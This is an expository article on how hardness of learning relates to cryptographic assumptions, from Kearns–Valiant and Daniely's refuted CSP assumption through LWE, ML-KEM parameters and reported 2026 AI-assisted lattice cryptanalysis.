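Any public-key scheme that encrypts single bits can replace RSA. *A Provably Secure Strong PUF based on LWE* (2023) gives the general theorem that if the scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks, no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn its decryption functions when the inputs are ciphertexts. The paper applies this to a physical unclonable function, a chip that identifies itself by its answers to challenges and whose designer is free to choose what it computes. The chip is protected against model theft, in that someone who records its answers to random challenges should not be able to train a model that imitates it.

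A classifier's designer has no such freedom, so it matters how simple an unlearnable rule can be. RSA decryption normally takes a long chain of multiplications. Kearns and Valiant shortened the chain by moving work into the examples. Each example lists the ciphertext y along with y², y⁴ and so on up to y²⁰⁴⁸, all modulo 3233. Anyone can compute these powers by repeated squaring. The decryption exponent is 2753 = 2048 + 512 + 128 + 64 + 1, so decrypting now means multiplying five of the twelve listed numbers. A circuit whose depth, or number of layers, is proportional to log n can do this.

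Michael Kharitonov showed in 1993 that circuits of some unspecified constant depth are hard to learn, but only by assuming that factoring takes nearly exponential time. The hardness of learning DNF formulas, which have depth two because they are an OR of ANDs, remained unproven. According to *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (2022), the underlying problem is that someone has to find, for each class of rules, an encryption scheme whose decryption can be computed by a rule in that class.

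### From hard learning problems to ciphers

A proof that learning is hard can rest on a weaker assumption than public-key encryption, namely that pseudorandom function families exist. Such a family is a set of functions, one for each secret key, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from tables of coin flips by querying them. If an efficient learner could predict these functions correctly on 90% of inputs, checking its hypothesis on fresh inputs would distinguish them from tables of coin flips, on which it would be right only half the time. MIT's *Crypto Basics 2* (2026), a lecture in the Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan course, proves that pseudorandom function families exist if and only if one-way functions do. It also uses the learning argument in reverse to show that no pseudorandom function can be a linear threshold function, because efficient algorithms can learn those.

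In 1993 Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton proved a converse in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*. They assumed there is a distribution over rules for which no efficient learner can predict the outputs of a randomly chosen rule even slightly better than by guessing. From this they built a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random.

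Suppose that a 1,000-bit key describes each rule. The generator takes a random key and 2,000 random unlabeled examples, and it outputs the examples with the labels that the rule assigns to them. The 2,000 one-bit labels replace the 1,000-bit key, so the output is 1,000 bits longer than the input.

To see why the output looks random, suppose some program D can tell the labels from coin flips, accepting real labels more often by a margin ε. Start with 2,000 coin flips and replace them with real labels one at a time. D's acceptance rate rises by ε in total, so at some position a single replacement raises it by at least ε/2000. Someone who knows all the labels before that position can predict the next one better than chance. She guesses it at random, fills the remaining positions with coin flips and runs D. If D accepts, she keeps her guess, and otherwise she reverses it. She is right with probability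 at least 1/2 + ε/2000. The earlier labels serve as her training data, so she has a learner that beats guessing, which contradicts the assumption.

The generator is enough to build private-key encryption, and running it takes little more work than applying the rule. Simple rules that are hard to learn would therefore give fast ciphers. The 1993 paper introduced learning parity with noise (LPN) as one candidate.

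Building a cipher from a hard learning problem, though, requires more than hardness in Valiant's sense. A class of rules is hard to PAC-learn if every efficient learner fails on some rule and some distribution of inputs, both of which may differ between learners. A cipher needs a single distribution over rules that defeats every efficient learner. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, treated this difference as an opportunity.

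### An assumption native to learning

Daniely and colleagues wanted to prove that natural classes such as DNF formulas are hard to learn, without embedding a cryptosystem in them. They could choose the hard distribution after seeing the learner, so they needed a weaker form of hardness than cryptography requires. They based their proofs on random constraint satisfaction problems instead of number theory. In these problems, many constraints, each on a few true-or-false variables, must all hold. The best-known example is K-SAT, in which each constraint is a clause of K variables.

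Their method starts from a sample in which every label is a coin flip. The probability that a fixed hypothesis gets fewer than a quarter of m such labels wrong is at most 2^(−m/8). A learner that uses q bits in total, including the examples it reads and its own randomness, can return at most 2^q different hypotheses. If m = 8(q + n), the probability that any of these fits the sample that well is at most 2^(−n). The learner can't succeed by memorising the sample, because the sample is larger than what it reads.

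An efficient learner for a class can be used to distinguish samples that fit some rule in the class from samples with random labels. It finds a hypothesis with few errors on the first kind but can't on the second, whatever form its hypothesis takes. If telling the two kinds apart is hard, then improper learning is hard too. This part of the paper is a theorem with no unproved premise, and it has held up longer than the rest.

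The remaining step is to turn constraints into examples. The constraint "most of x₃, not-x₇ and x₉ are true" becomes a vector with 1 in position 3, −1 in position 7, 1 in position 9 and 0 elsewhere. An assignment becomes a list of weights, 1 for true and −1 for false. The weighted sum of the vector's entries is positive exactly when the constraint holds. An assignment that satisfies 95% of the constraints is therefore a halfspace, or single threshold node, that puts 95% of the vectors on its positive side. Flipping the signs of a random half of the vectors and labelling those "negative" gives a sample with both labels. If the constraints were random, the labels are random and independent of the vectors.

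Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can refute random 3-SAT formulas with C·n clauses, for any large constant C. A refutation algorithm must certify that almost all random formulas have no satisfying assignment, and must never certify this of a satisfiable formula. Daniely and colleagues needed a much stronger assumption, because an efficient learner may read any polynomial number of examples, so refutation had to stay hard with n^d constraints for every d. More constraints make refutation easier, since an algorithm can ignore some. They therefore assumed that for each d, refutation with n^d constraints is hard for every sufficiently complicated type of constraint that meets certain conditions.

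They called the assumption strong, but offered two kinds of evidence for it. Worst-case versions of the problem were already known to be NP-hard, or conjectured to be hard, for these types of constraint. They also proved that refutations by resolution, a simple logical proof system, need length at least 2^(c√n) for some constant c. This rules out efficient refutation by solvers that try values for one variable after another, which included most practical SAT solvers of the time.

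The assumption would have implied that DNF formulas are hard to learn when the number of terms grows with n, however slowly. Valiant had shown in 1984 that they are easy to learn when the number of terms is constant. Halfspaces would also have been hard to learn from noisy labels, even for a learner allowed to make any constant multiple of the errors made by the best halfspace. Intersections of halfspaces would have been hard to learn too, and the paper outlined how hardness might be proved for intersections of just four.

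### How the assumption failed

In *How to refute a random CSP* (2015), Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer showed that the assumption is false, including in all three cases the learning results used. Majority constraints are one counterexample.

Suppose that each constraint requires a majority of its 25 literals to be true, and count a true literal as +1 and a false one as −1. Suppose also that an assignment gives 25 out of every 26 constraints a bare majority, with total +1, and makes all the literals false in the remaining one, with total −25. The average total is then 0, and the average squared total is (25 + 625)/26 = 25. Both match the values for 25 fair coin flips, so if the true literals are spread evenly across the positions, a test that compares literals two at a time can't distinguish them from coin flips. Yet the assignment satisfies 96% of the constraints. Daniely and colleagues had assumed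 that no efficient algorithm could distinguish instances with such assignments from random ones, in which the best assignment satisfies about half the constraints.

Examining four literals at a time is enough to distinguish the imagined assignment from fair coins. The average fourth power of the total is 15,025 for the imagined assignment and 1,825 for fair coins, because the rare cases in which every literal is false add so much to the first average. Allen and colleagues proved that if four literals at a time always look like fair coins, at least 10% of the majority constraints must fail.

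An algorithm then has to certify that the literals look like fair coins under all 2ⁿ assignments. For two literals at a time, the correlation under an assignment x is proportional to xᵀAx, where the matrix A records which variables occur together. The largest eigenvalue of A bounds the correlation for every x, and computers can find it quickly. For four literals at a time, the rows and columns of the matrix stand for pairs of variables, so it has n² of each. The bound becomes useful once there are about n² constraints, up to logarithmic factors.

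A distribution over strings is t-wise uniform if any t positions look like independent fair coins. The general theorem shows that if no such distribution produces only strings that satisfy a given type of constraint, about n^(t/2) random constraints are enough for efficient refutation. For majority and the constraints behind the DNF result, t is 4. For the constraints behind the four-halfspace result, t is 3, so about n^1.5 constraints are enough. These numbers stay the same as the constraints get larger, whereas the assumption required the difficulty of refutation to grow without limit.

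The resolution lower bound remains correct, but it doesn't show what an algorithm that computes eigenvalues can do with the same constraints. Allen and colleagues disproved the assumption behind the learning results, which left those results without a proof, but they didn't find a fast way to learn DNF formulas.

### What replaced it

Daniely and colleagues had already suggested a fallback assumption that involves only K-SAT. It says that for every d there is a K large enough that refuting random K-SAT formulas with n^d clauses is hard. The 2015 attack doesn't threaten this version. A K-literal clause fails only when all its literals are false, so every assignment of truth values that makes an odd number of literals true satisfies it. If we choose uniformly among these assignments, any K − 1 of the values are independent and uniformly random. The attack therefore needs about n^(K/2) clauses,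 which is more than n^d when K is large enough. Allen and colleagues found the assumption plausible, perhaps even with K not much larger than 2d.

For halfspaces, Amit Daniely used another replacement assumption, based on XOR constraints. Each constraint fixes whether an even or odd number of k chosen variables is true. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, Gaussian elimination finds it. The problem appears to become hard only when no assignment satisfies them all, for example when the best one satisfies 90%.

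Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, showed that nearly all of the known hardness results follow from a single assumption. The assumption concerns local pseudorandom generators, which Oded Goldreich proposed in 2000. Such a generator stretches n secret bits into n^s output bits, each computed from only k of the secret bits by a fixed function P. The choice of which k secret bits determine each output bit is random and public. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every s there are some k and P for which no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output from coin flips with an advantage above one third.

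Each output bit then becomes a labelled example, with its k positions as the input and the bit as the label. Someone who knows the secret bits can write the rule as a DNF formula with at most 2^k terms, one for each k-bit pattern on which P outputs 1. A learner that predicted unseen output bits would distinguish the generator from coin flips. Generators whose output grows faster rule out learners that read more examples, but they may need a larger k. The result therefore covers any growing number of terms, but not a fixed number.

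For a few results they need a specific P, which Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett proposed in 2016:

$$P(z) = z_1 \oplus \dots \oplus z_a \oplus \mathrm{MAJ}(z_{a+1},\dots,z_{a+b}).$$

The first part of P takes the parity of a bits, and the second takes a majority vote of b others. Applebaum and Lovett conjectured that the generator is secure when it stretches n bits to nˢ if a ≥ 5s and b > 36s. For a stretch to n², each output must therefore read at least 83 bits, with 10 in the parity and 73 in the majority vote. Any nine of these bits look like fair coin flips, because they leave out at least one bit of the parity. The attack of Allen and colleagues would therefore need about n⁵ outputs, and the generator gives only n². The majority vote is there to stop algebraic attacks, which would solve for the secret bits if P were a pure parity.

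| Class of rules | Claim from the 2013 assumption | Support after its refutation |
|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas | Hard with any growing number of terms | Random K-SAT gives hardness above log n terms; local generators restore the full claim |
| Halfspaces with noisy labels | Hard to approximate within any constant factor | Random k-XOR gives the same claim |
| Intersections of halfspaces | Hard for any growing number | Random K-SAT gives hardness above log n; local generators restore the full claim |
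| Intersections of four halfspaces | Possible route to hardness | No useful bound |
| Finite automata | Hard | RSA already gave this |

Daniely and Vardi prove that learning intersections of a constant number k of halfspaces takes time at least n^(βk). Applebaum and Lovett's conjecture allows β = 1/11. For four halfspaces the bound is n^(4/11), which is less than the time needed to read one n-bit example, so the bound is nontrivial only for more than eleven halfspaces.

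The 2021 paper also proves new hardness results under the same general assumption. ReLU networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn if the number of hidden units grows with n, and networks of depth three are hard even when the inputs are Gaussian, so simple inputs don't make networks easy to learn in general. But the hard networks still contain the generator's secret bits, much as the networks in Marro and Lombardi's proof contained formulas. The 2021 paper lists only one earlier hardness result as not following from local generators. That result, by the same two researchers, relies on random K-SAT and is closer to ordinary networks because it covers weights drawn from some natural distributions.

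### Problems equivalent to cryptography

Any of these proposals could fail, as the 2013 assumption did, so complexity theorists have also looked for problems that are hard if any cryptography is possible.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, linked one-way functions to a problem that people had studied since before modern cryptography. The problem is to compute the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written Kᵗ(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Hirahara's reduction also used an approximate form of this problem. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard on average, meaning that for some polynomial p, no efficient randomised algorithm computes Kᵗ correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The time limit t can be any polynomial that is at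 least (1 + ε)n for some constant ε > 0.

The one-way function takes a length ℓ and a program of that length, runs the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert it could compute Kᵗ(x) by asking for a program of length 1 that prints x, then one of length 2, and so on until the inverter succeeds.

An inverter may fail on rare outputs, so the proof has to show that these don't cover too many strings. Every n-bit string x has a program of length at most n plus a constant, "print x". A random program of the right length therefore prints x with probability at least about 2^(−n). The length is also random, which lowers this probability by a factor of roughly n. So no string is much rarer among the function's outputs than among uniformly random strings, and an inverter that seldom fails on the outputs gives the right answer for most strings.

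In 1985, Leonid Levin described a universal one-way function, which is secure if any one-way function exists. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography*, the complexity theorist Eric Allender calls Levin's construction "very artificial" and welcomes the Liu–Pass result for connecting one-way functions to a natural problem.

*Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) shows that if one-way functions don't exist, efficient algorithms can learn on average even with noisy labels and an unknown distribution of inputs. This strengthens the 1993 converse and implies that several versions of average-case learning are equally hard. For example, predicting slightly better than chance with queries is feasible exactly when learning from noisy random examples is. There is no such theorem for worst-case learning, but Goldberg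 and Kabanets (2025) show that proving it NP-hard by certain non-adaptive reductions would make it possible to derive a form of one-way function from the worst-case hardness of NP.

For public-key encryption, the corresponding problem is about learning. *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2025) defines a problem in which the learner gets the code of a program that generates examples (y, f(y) + noise), where a small circuit can compute f. The learner must output a small circuit that approximates f on at least a third of fresh inputs. Kearns and Valiant's argument shows why public-key encryption makes this hard. Everyone has access to an encryption program with the public key built in, and that program is an example of such code, with decryption as f.

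The new result is the converse, that public-key encryption exists if the problem is hard. Worst-case hardness is enough if the problem is restricted to computationally shallow code. Roughly, code is shallow if the shortest program that prints it quickly is barely longer than the shortest program that prints it with no time limit. Suppose an attacker solves all but a tiny fraction of randomly generated instances. A very slow program could list the exceptions, so each one has an unusually short description, based on its position in the list. The exceptions are therefore not shallow, so the attacker must succeed on every shallow instance.

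Liu and colleagues describe their problem as a generalisation of LWE, which is the case where f is linear. The hardness of LWE is therefore a stronger assumption than public-key encryption requires. If the learner sees only examples and not the code that produces them, worst-case hardness characterises one-way functions rather than public-key encryption.

A designer still can't build on these problems the way RSA's designers built on factoring. Levin's function is the clearest example. It treats part of its input as a program and runs it on the rest. If a one-way function exists, some program computes it, perhaps one of 1,000 bits. A random input contains that program with probability 2^(−1000). This probability is a constant, so the theorem holds, but strengthening the function in the standard way, by evaluating many independent copies, would take about 2^1000 copies, which is too many to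 be practical.

The Liu–Pass function is also too complicated for practical use, according to Quanta Magazine, though the cryptographer Yuval Ishai doesn't consider this a fundamental limitation. Even with a simpler version, a designer would have to know how large n must be for an attack to take 2^128 operations. The equivalence holds only up to polynomial factors, so it doesn't determine that number. For RSA, the number comes from decades of experiments with factoring algorithms. A classifier designer would face a further problem, because Kᵗ concerns random strings and no known reduction turns finding a string's shortest program into fooling an image classifier.

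### Criteria for a good assumption

Cryptographers have tried to set standards for which assumptions are acceptable. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor proposed judging an assumption by how easily someone could show that it is false. In the best case, a sponsor can publish random challenges and check the answers quickly, and anyone with an algorithm that refutes the assumption can win. The RSA Factoring Challenges worked like this. In *Cryptographic Assumptions: A Position Paper* (2016), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai added the requirement that an assumption not depend on the construction it is used to prove secure. Otherwise a designer could assume that the scheme is secure, which would make the proof worthless.

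RSA passes both tests, so Kearns and Valiant's theorem has the best foundation of any result here, even if the rules it proves unlearnable are artificial. Random K-SAT is independent of any scheme but does less well on Naor's test. The assumption is only that some sufficiently large K works, so breaking it for K = 10 doesn't rule out K = 20. A contest would also need satisfiable formulas that look random, and the assumption doesn't specify how to generate them. The assumption would also be true even if algorithms failed only on a few strange formulas. The broader 2013 assumption had the same weaknesses, and refuting it took a theorem covering constraints of every size.

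Daniely and Vardi's two assumptions differ in a similar way. They use the general one wherever they can because it is weaker, requiring only that some local generator is secure. But no attack on a particular generator could refute it. The specific version, with parity and majority, is riskier and easier to test. A sponsor could flip a coin to choose between the generator's output and a random string, then publish the chosen string with the generator's random wiring. Anyone who could reliably guess the coin flip more than two thirds of the time would refute the assumption for that size. If many people tried and failed, that would be evidence for the assumption. RSA has evidence of this kind, but people have had much less time to attack this generator.

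Kᵗ in its original form does badly on Naor's test. A contestant can prove that a string has a short program by presenting one, but the sponsor has no quick way to check that no shorter program exists. The one-way function derived from Kᵗ is easier to test, since the sponsor can check an inverse just by running a program. For white-box learning, the sponsor would have to supply worst-case instances and know that they are shallow, and there is no known efficient way to do either.

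Machine-learning security already has the kind of contest Naor wanted. A lab can publish a trained network, invite people to fool it, and check each entry by running the network once and looking at the image. The assumption that nobody can win would still fail Goldwasser and Kalai's test, because it is the security claim itself.

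## What makes learning with errors the leading candidate?

Learning with errors (LWE), the task of solving random linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong, does well on both Naor's test and Goldwasser and Kalai's. Unlike factoring and local generators, LWE also has a theorem showing that an algorithm for random instances would yield one for every instance of an older lattice problem.

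### Noisy equations

Learning parity with noise (LPN), the 1993 candidate of Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton, is the version modulo 2. The secret s is a string of n bits. Each example consists of a random n-bit string a and the bit

$$b = \langle a, s\rangle + e \bmod 2, \qquad \langle a,s\rangle = a_1s_1 + \dots + a_ns_n,$$

where e is 1 with some fixed probability η below one half. The task is to find s. As with XOR constraints, Gaussian elimination is enough if there are no errors, and it needs only slightly more than n examples. But elimination adds equations together, and the errors pile up. At an error rate of 10%, the sum of 100 equations is correct with probability only 1/2 + 10^(−10), so it carries almost no information.

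The best general attack, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2000, uses a huge supply of examples to keep the number of additions low. It finds pairs of examples that agree on a block of positions and adds them, which cancels those positions. After about (log n)/2 rounds, the remaining equations have only a few unknowns, and each equation is the sum of about √n original ones. The attack takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), slightly less than exponential.

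LWE replaces the modulus 2 with a larger modulus q, so errors can be small or large. The secret s is a vector of n whole numbers modulo q. Each example is a random vector a together with b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q, where e comes from a distribution concentrated near zero. The search problem is to find s. The decision problem is to tell such examples from pairs (a, b) in which b is uniformly random. For many choices of q, the two problems are equivalent up to polynomial factors.

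A small instance has two unknowns, modulus 13 and errors of at most 1. Without errors, two of its equations are

$$3s_1 + 5s_2 = 8, \qquad 2s_1 + 7s_2 = 5 \pmod{13}.$$

Multiplying the first equation by 2 and the second by 3, then subtracting, gives 11s₂ = 12. Dividing by 11 modulo 13 means multiplying by 6, because 6 × 11 = 66 leaves remainder 1. So s₂ = 72 mod 13 = 7, and substituting back gives s₁ = 4.

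If the right-hand sides are instead 9 and 4, with errors of +1 and −1, the same steps give s₂ = 3 and s₁ = 11, which is far from the secret. The subtraction combined the two errors into −5. Over the real numbers, dividing by 11 would have shrunk this error to less than one half in size. Modulo 13, dividing by 11 means multiplying by 6, which turns the error into −30, equivalent to 9.

The secret can still be found. Each error can be −1, 0 or 1, so the two noisy equations leave nine candidates. A third equation, 5s₁ + s₂ ≈ 1, rules out all of them except (4, 7). With n unknowns, the same search goes through 3ⁿ candidates.

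The secret also works as a trapdoor. In the encryption scheme that Oded Regev published with the problem in 2005, the public key is a list of noisy equations. To encrypt a bit, a sender adds up a random selection of them and, if the bit is 1, adds about q/2 to the right-hand side. Adding the first and third equations above gives 8s₁ + 6s₂ ≈ 10, and adding 6 for a 1-bit changes 10 to 16, or 3 modulo 13. The secret's owner computes 3 − (8 × 4 + 6 × 7) = −71, which is 7 modulo 13. That is closer to 6 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

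This works because the sum of many small errors is still small compared with q. In LPN, where an error is either present or absent, the sum soon becomes close to a uniformly random bit. Michael Alekhnovich built public-key encryption from a form of LPN in 2003, but the error rate had to be as low as about 1/√n.

### Regev's theorem

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, such as the corners of a tiling by identical slanted boxes. Finding its shortest nonzero vector, even approximately, appears to be very hard in high dimensions. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, current version 2024) links this problem to learning with errors (LWE).

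Regev's theorem concerns learning with errors (LWE) when the errors follow a bell-shaped distribution proportional to exp(−πx²/(αq)²), where α is between 0 and 1 and αq > 2√n. If an efficient algorithm solves LWE with such errors, then an efficient quantum algorithm can, for every n-dimensional lattice, estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector to within a factor of about n/α, up to logarithmic factors. It can also find n linearly independent lattice vectors, the longest of which is within a similar factor of the shortest possible.

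The proof is a loop that starts with long random lattice vectors and makes them shorter. Each pass first combines the LWE solver with the current vectors to build a decoder, which takes a point near a related lattice and finds the nearest lattice point. It then uses the decoder to produce shorter vectors. This second step needs a quantum computer. A classical computer makes a test point by choosing a lattice point and moving slightly off it, so the decoder would only return the lattice point the computer had already chosen. A quantum computer can do this for a superposition of lattice points, but it then has to erase the record of which lattice point each test point came from, and it can use the decoder to do so. A quantum Fourier transform converts the result into shorter vectors.

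Chris Peikert removed the quantum step in 2009 for the problem of estimating the shortest length, but only for moduli exponentially large in n. In 2013 Brakerski, Langlois, Peikert, Regev and Stehlé extended this result to polynomial moduli. However, their proof shows that LWE with n unknowns is as hard as lattice problems in only about √n dimensions.

The theorem mainly helps by ruling out a badly chosen distribution, the mistake that broke the Merkle-Hellman cryptosystem. There are no weak secrets either, because anyone can choose a random vector t and add ⟨a, t⟩ to each right-hand side, which changes the secret from s to the uniformly random s + t. An algorithm that works for a noticeable fraction of secrets can therefore be made to work for all of them.

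The lattice problems in the theorem are not believed to be NP-hard, because Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed that estimating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a factor of about √n is in NP ∩ coNP, and the factor in the theorem is much larger. The theorem also doesn't determine how large n must be for a particular level of security, because the reduction calls the LWE solver a very large polynomial number of times, so designers choose n based on known attacks.

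### Parameters and the best attacks

The most widely used scheme is ML-KEM, which two parties use to agree on an encryption key. The US standards agency NIST published it in August 2024. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), most web servers and browsers support it, and Signal and iMessage use it in their messaging protocols.

ML-KEM uses a structured version of LWE, called Module-LWE, to keep keys short. The unknowns are the coefficients of k polynomials with 256 coefficients each, and the equations come from multiplying polynomials and replacing X²⁵⁶ with −1. One random polynomial thus supplies the coefficients of 256 related equations. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that one key exchange with ML-KEM-768 takes 2,272 bytes of traffic, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve method it replaces.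 FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured LWE, needs about 31,000 bytes at the same security level.

The parameters below come from *An Agile Homomorphic Encryption and ML-KEM Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Health Data Processing* (2026). The last row gives estimates of the computation needed to run the main step of the best classical attack once. The designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, submitted these estimates to NIST.

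| | ML-KEM-512 | ML-KEM-768 | ML-KEM-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials in the secret (k) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unknowns | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Modulus q | 3,329 | 3,329 | 3,329 |
| Range of secrets and key errors | −3 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| NIST security level | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Estimated operations | about 2^118 | about 2^182 | about 2^256 |

In that attack, the public equations define a lattice in which the secret and the errors together form an unusually short vector. An algorithm called BKZ looks for this vector by repeatedly finding short vectors in blocks of d dimensions. For each block it runs a sieve, which keeps a long list of lattice vectors and subtracts pairs that are close together to get shorter ones. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the sieve's running time as about 2^(0.292d) on a classical computer and 2^(0.257d) on a quantum one. Attacking ML-KEM-512 requires blocks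 of about 400 dimensions, so a quantum computer would speed up the sieve by a factor of only about 2^14, and that assumes a particular kind of quantum memory. Both running times are heuristic estimates for particular algorithms, and a better algorithm could lower them.

The requirement αq > 2√n in Regev's theorem also matters in practice, because Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge published an attack in 2011 that works well when errors are small. If an error can only be −1, 0 or 1, then x = b − ⟨a, s⟩ satisfies x(x − 1)(x + 1) = 0, an exact equation of degree three in the unknowns. Treating every product of unknowns as a new unknown turns these equations into a linear system without errors. For the small example above, this system has nine unknowns, so a few more than nine equations would usually be enough to solve it by ordinary elimination.

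ML-KEM's errors are too small for the theorem to apply. With 512 unknowns, the theorem requires a standard deviation of about 18, but ML-KEM-512 uses about 1.2 for its secrets and key errors. Arora and Ge's attack still fails because it has too few equations. Each error can take seven values, so the attack's equations have degree seven, and solving them requires about 2 × 10^15 equations, while a public key provides 512. ML-KEM's security therefore rests on the failure of known attacks, and the theorem is evidence that this type of problem is sound.

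### Attacks that use machine learning

LWE is a learning problem, so an attacker can try to solve it by training a model. In 2022 Emily Wenger, Mingjie Chen, François Charton and Kristin Lauter trained transformers, the networks behind language models, to predict b from a. Once a model predicts better than chance, the attacker changes one entry of a and checks whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the corresponding entry of the secret is probably zero.

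The first SALSA attack used a transformer to recover secrets with up to 128 entries when only a few were 1 and the rest were 0. A 2023 version, which used lattice reduction to make the data less random before training, reached 350 entries with 60 ones, at a much larger modulus than ML-KEM's. In 2024, a benchmark by Wenger and colleagues tested attacks on secrets with as many entries as ML-KEM-512's, at the same modulus. The transformer attack recovered secrets with nine nonzero entries, and a simpler statistical attack recovered secrets with eleven. A real ML-KEM-512 secret has about 350 nonzero entries, so these attacks don't threaten the standard, but they are a reason to avoid very sparse secrets.

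### Quantum claims and AI-generated attacks

On 10 April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) seemed to seriously threaten the LWE assumption by claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain polynomial ratios of modulus to noise. By Regev's theorem, the algorithm would also have solved approximate shortest-vector problems in all lattices. Eight days later, Chen withdrew the claim after reporting an error in the ninth step, which Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found independently. A published rebuttal disputes a 2025 attempt to repair the algorithm. Fernandez calculates that a correct repair would still solve only instances with many equations and small noise, which excludes every deployed parameter set.

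In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm inspired Shor's, claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, in which the solver receives many quantum states that hide the same number. Regev had shown in 2002 that such an algorithm could be used to solve a lattice problem. Within days Daniel Apon found a gap in Simon's proof, and Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then showed that the procedure discards too much information to recover the hidden number efficiently. Simon hasn't withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that Simon's October reply doesn't remove the obstruction. Ngo's *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli* presents a fast quantum algorithm that does work for a related problem, but it needs more samples than standard LWE can supply.

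The result that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026 is more serious, at least in theory. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for module lattices, the structured kind behind ML-KEM. Before the paper was published, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result was correct, structured LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". After publication, he added that the cost also grows exponentially in a power of the rank k, the number of polynomials in the secret. Tsai (2026) reproduces this qualification in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

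The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, gives the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For polynomials with n coefficients, it is

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}.$$

For fixed k, the number of operations this attack needs grows far more slowly than exponentially in n. But ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and raises k for more security, which makes the attack slower. The panel estimates that attacking ML-KEM-512 this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, so the older attacks remain much faster. It considers improvements to the new attack likely and advises users to choose the highest security level that is practical for them.

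*Module Lattice Security (Part IV)*, a preprint from May 2026, went further and claimed a polynomial-time quantum attack on Module-LWE. The panel later judged all known attacks on the standards to be far beyond practical reach, an assessment that does not support the preprint's claim.

The same episode slightly strengthened the case for unstructured LWE. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said that its three other papers had increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. CIRG agrees that the papers strengthen the theoretical foundations, and reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. This matters for machine learning because the hardness results for learning assume that unstructured LWE or problems on general lattices are hard.

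AI systems have produced other lattice attacks in 2026. In July, Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme based on a different lattice problem, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it from NIST's competition.

A different threat comes from OpenAI's 26 October claim that an internal model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked the proof in the proof language Lean, and that Russell Impagliazzo and other specialists agreed to examine it. If the proof is correct, it also removes the exponential-time assumption behind the stronger of Blanc and colleagues' bounds on learning from few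 examples.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applies the claimed algorithm to LWE. ChatGPT wrote the document with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. Under conditions on the noise, the attack divides the exponent of a brute-force search by roughly the square root of a logarithm. The document presents this as an exposition for mathematicians to check, and says the method starts to help only at astronomical sizes. A polynomial-time algorithm for LWE would invalidate the learning results below, but a saving this small would not affect those that assume only polynomial hardness.

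### Layers in continuous data

A neural network takes real numbers as inputs, so an assumption about arithmetic modulo q is awkward to apply to it. In 2021 Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang defined a version over the reals, continuous LWE (CLWE). The secret is now a direction, a vector w of length 1 in n dimensions. An example consists of a point y and a label z between 0 and 1, with joint density proportional to

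$$e^{-\pi\|y\|^2}\sum_{k\in\mathbb{Z}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\pi\,\big(z+k-\gamma\langle w,y\rangle\big)^2}{\beta^2}\right).$$

The point y is an ordinary Gaussian point, and its label z is γ⟨w, y⟩ plus a small Gaussian error of width β, modulo 1. The labels repeat along w with frequency γ.

If we keep only the points whose label is 0, the sum is large only where γ⟨w, y⟩ is close to a whole number, so the points lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to w. These layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes, are about 1/γ apart and β/γ thick. In any direction perpendicular to w, the data follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution. Even along w, the mean, variance and other low-order moments differ from those of a Gaussian by an amount exponentially small in γ². Anyone who knows w can see the layers immediately, but finding them without knowing w would require guessing its direction almost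 exactly, because a small tilt blurs neighbouring layers together.

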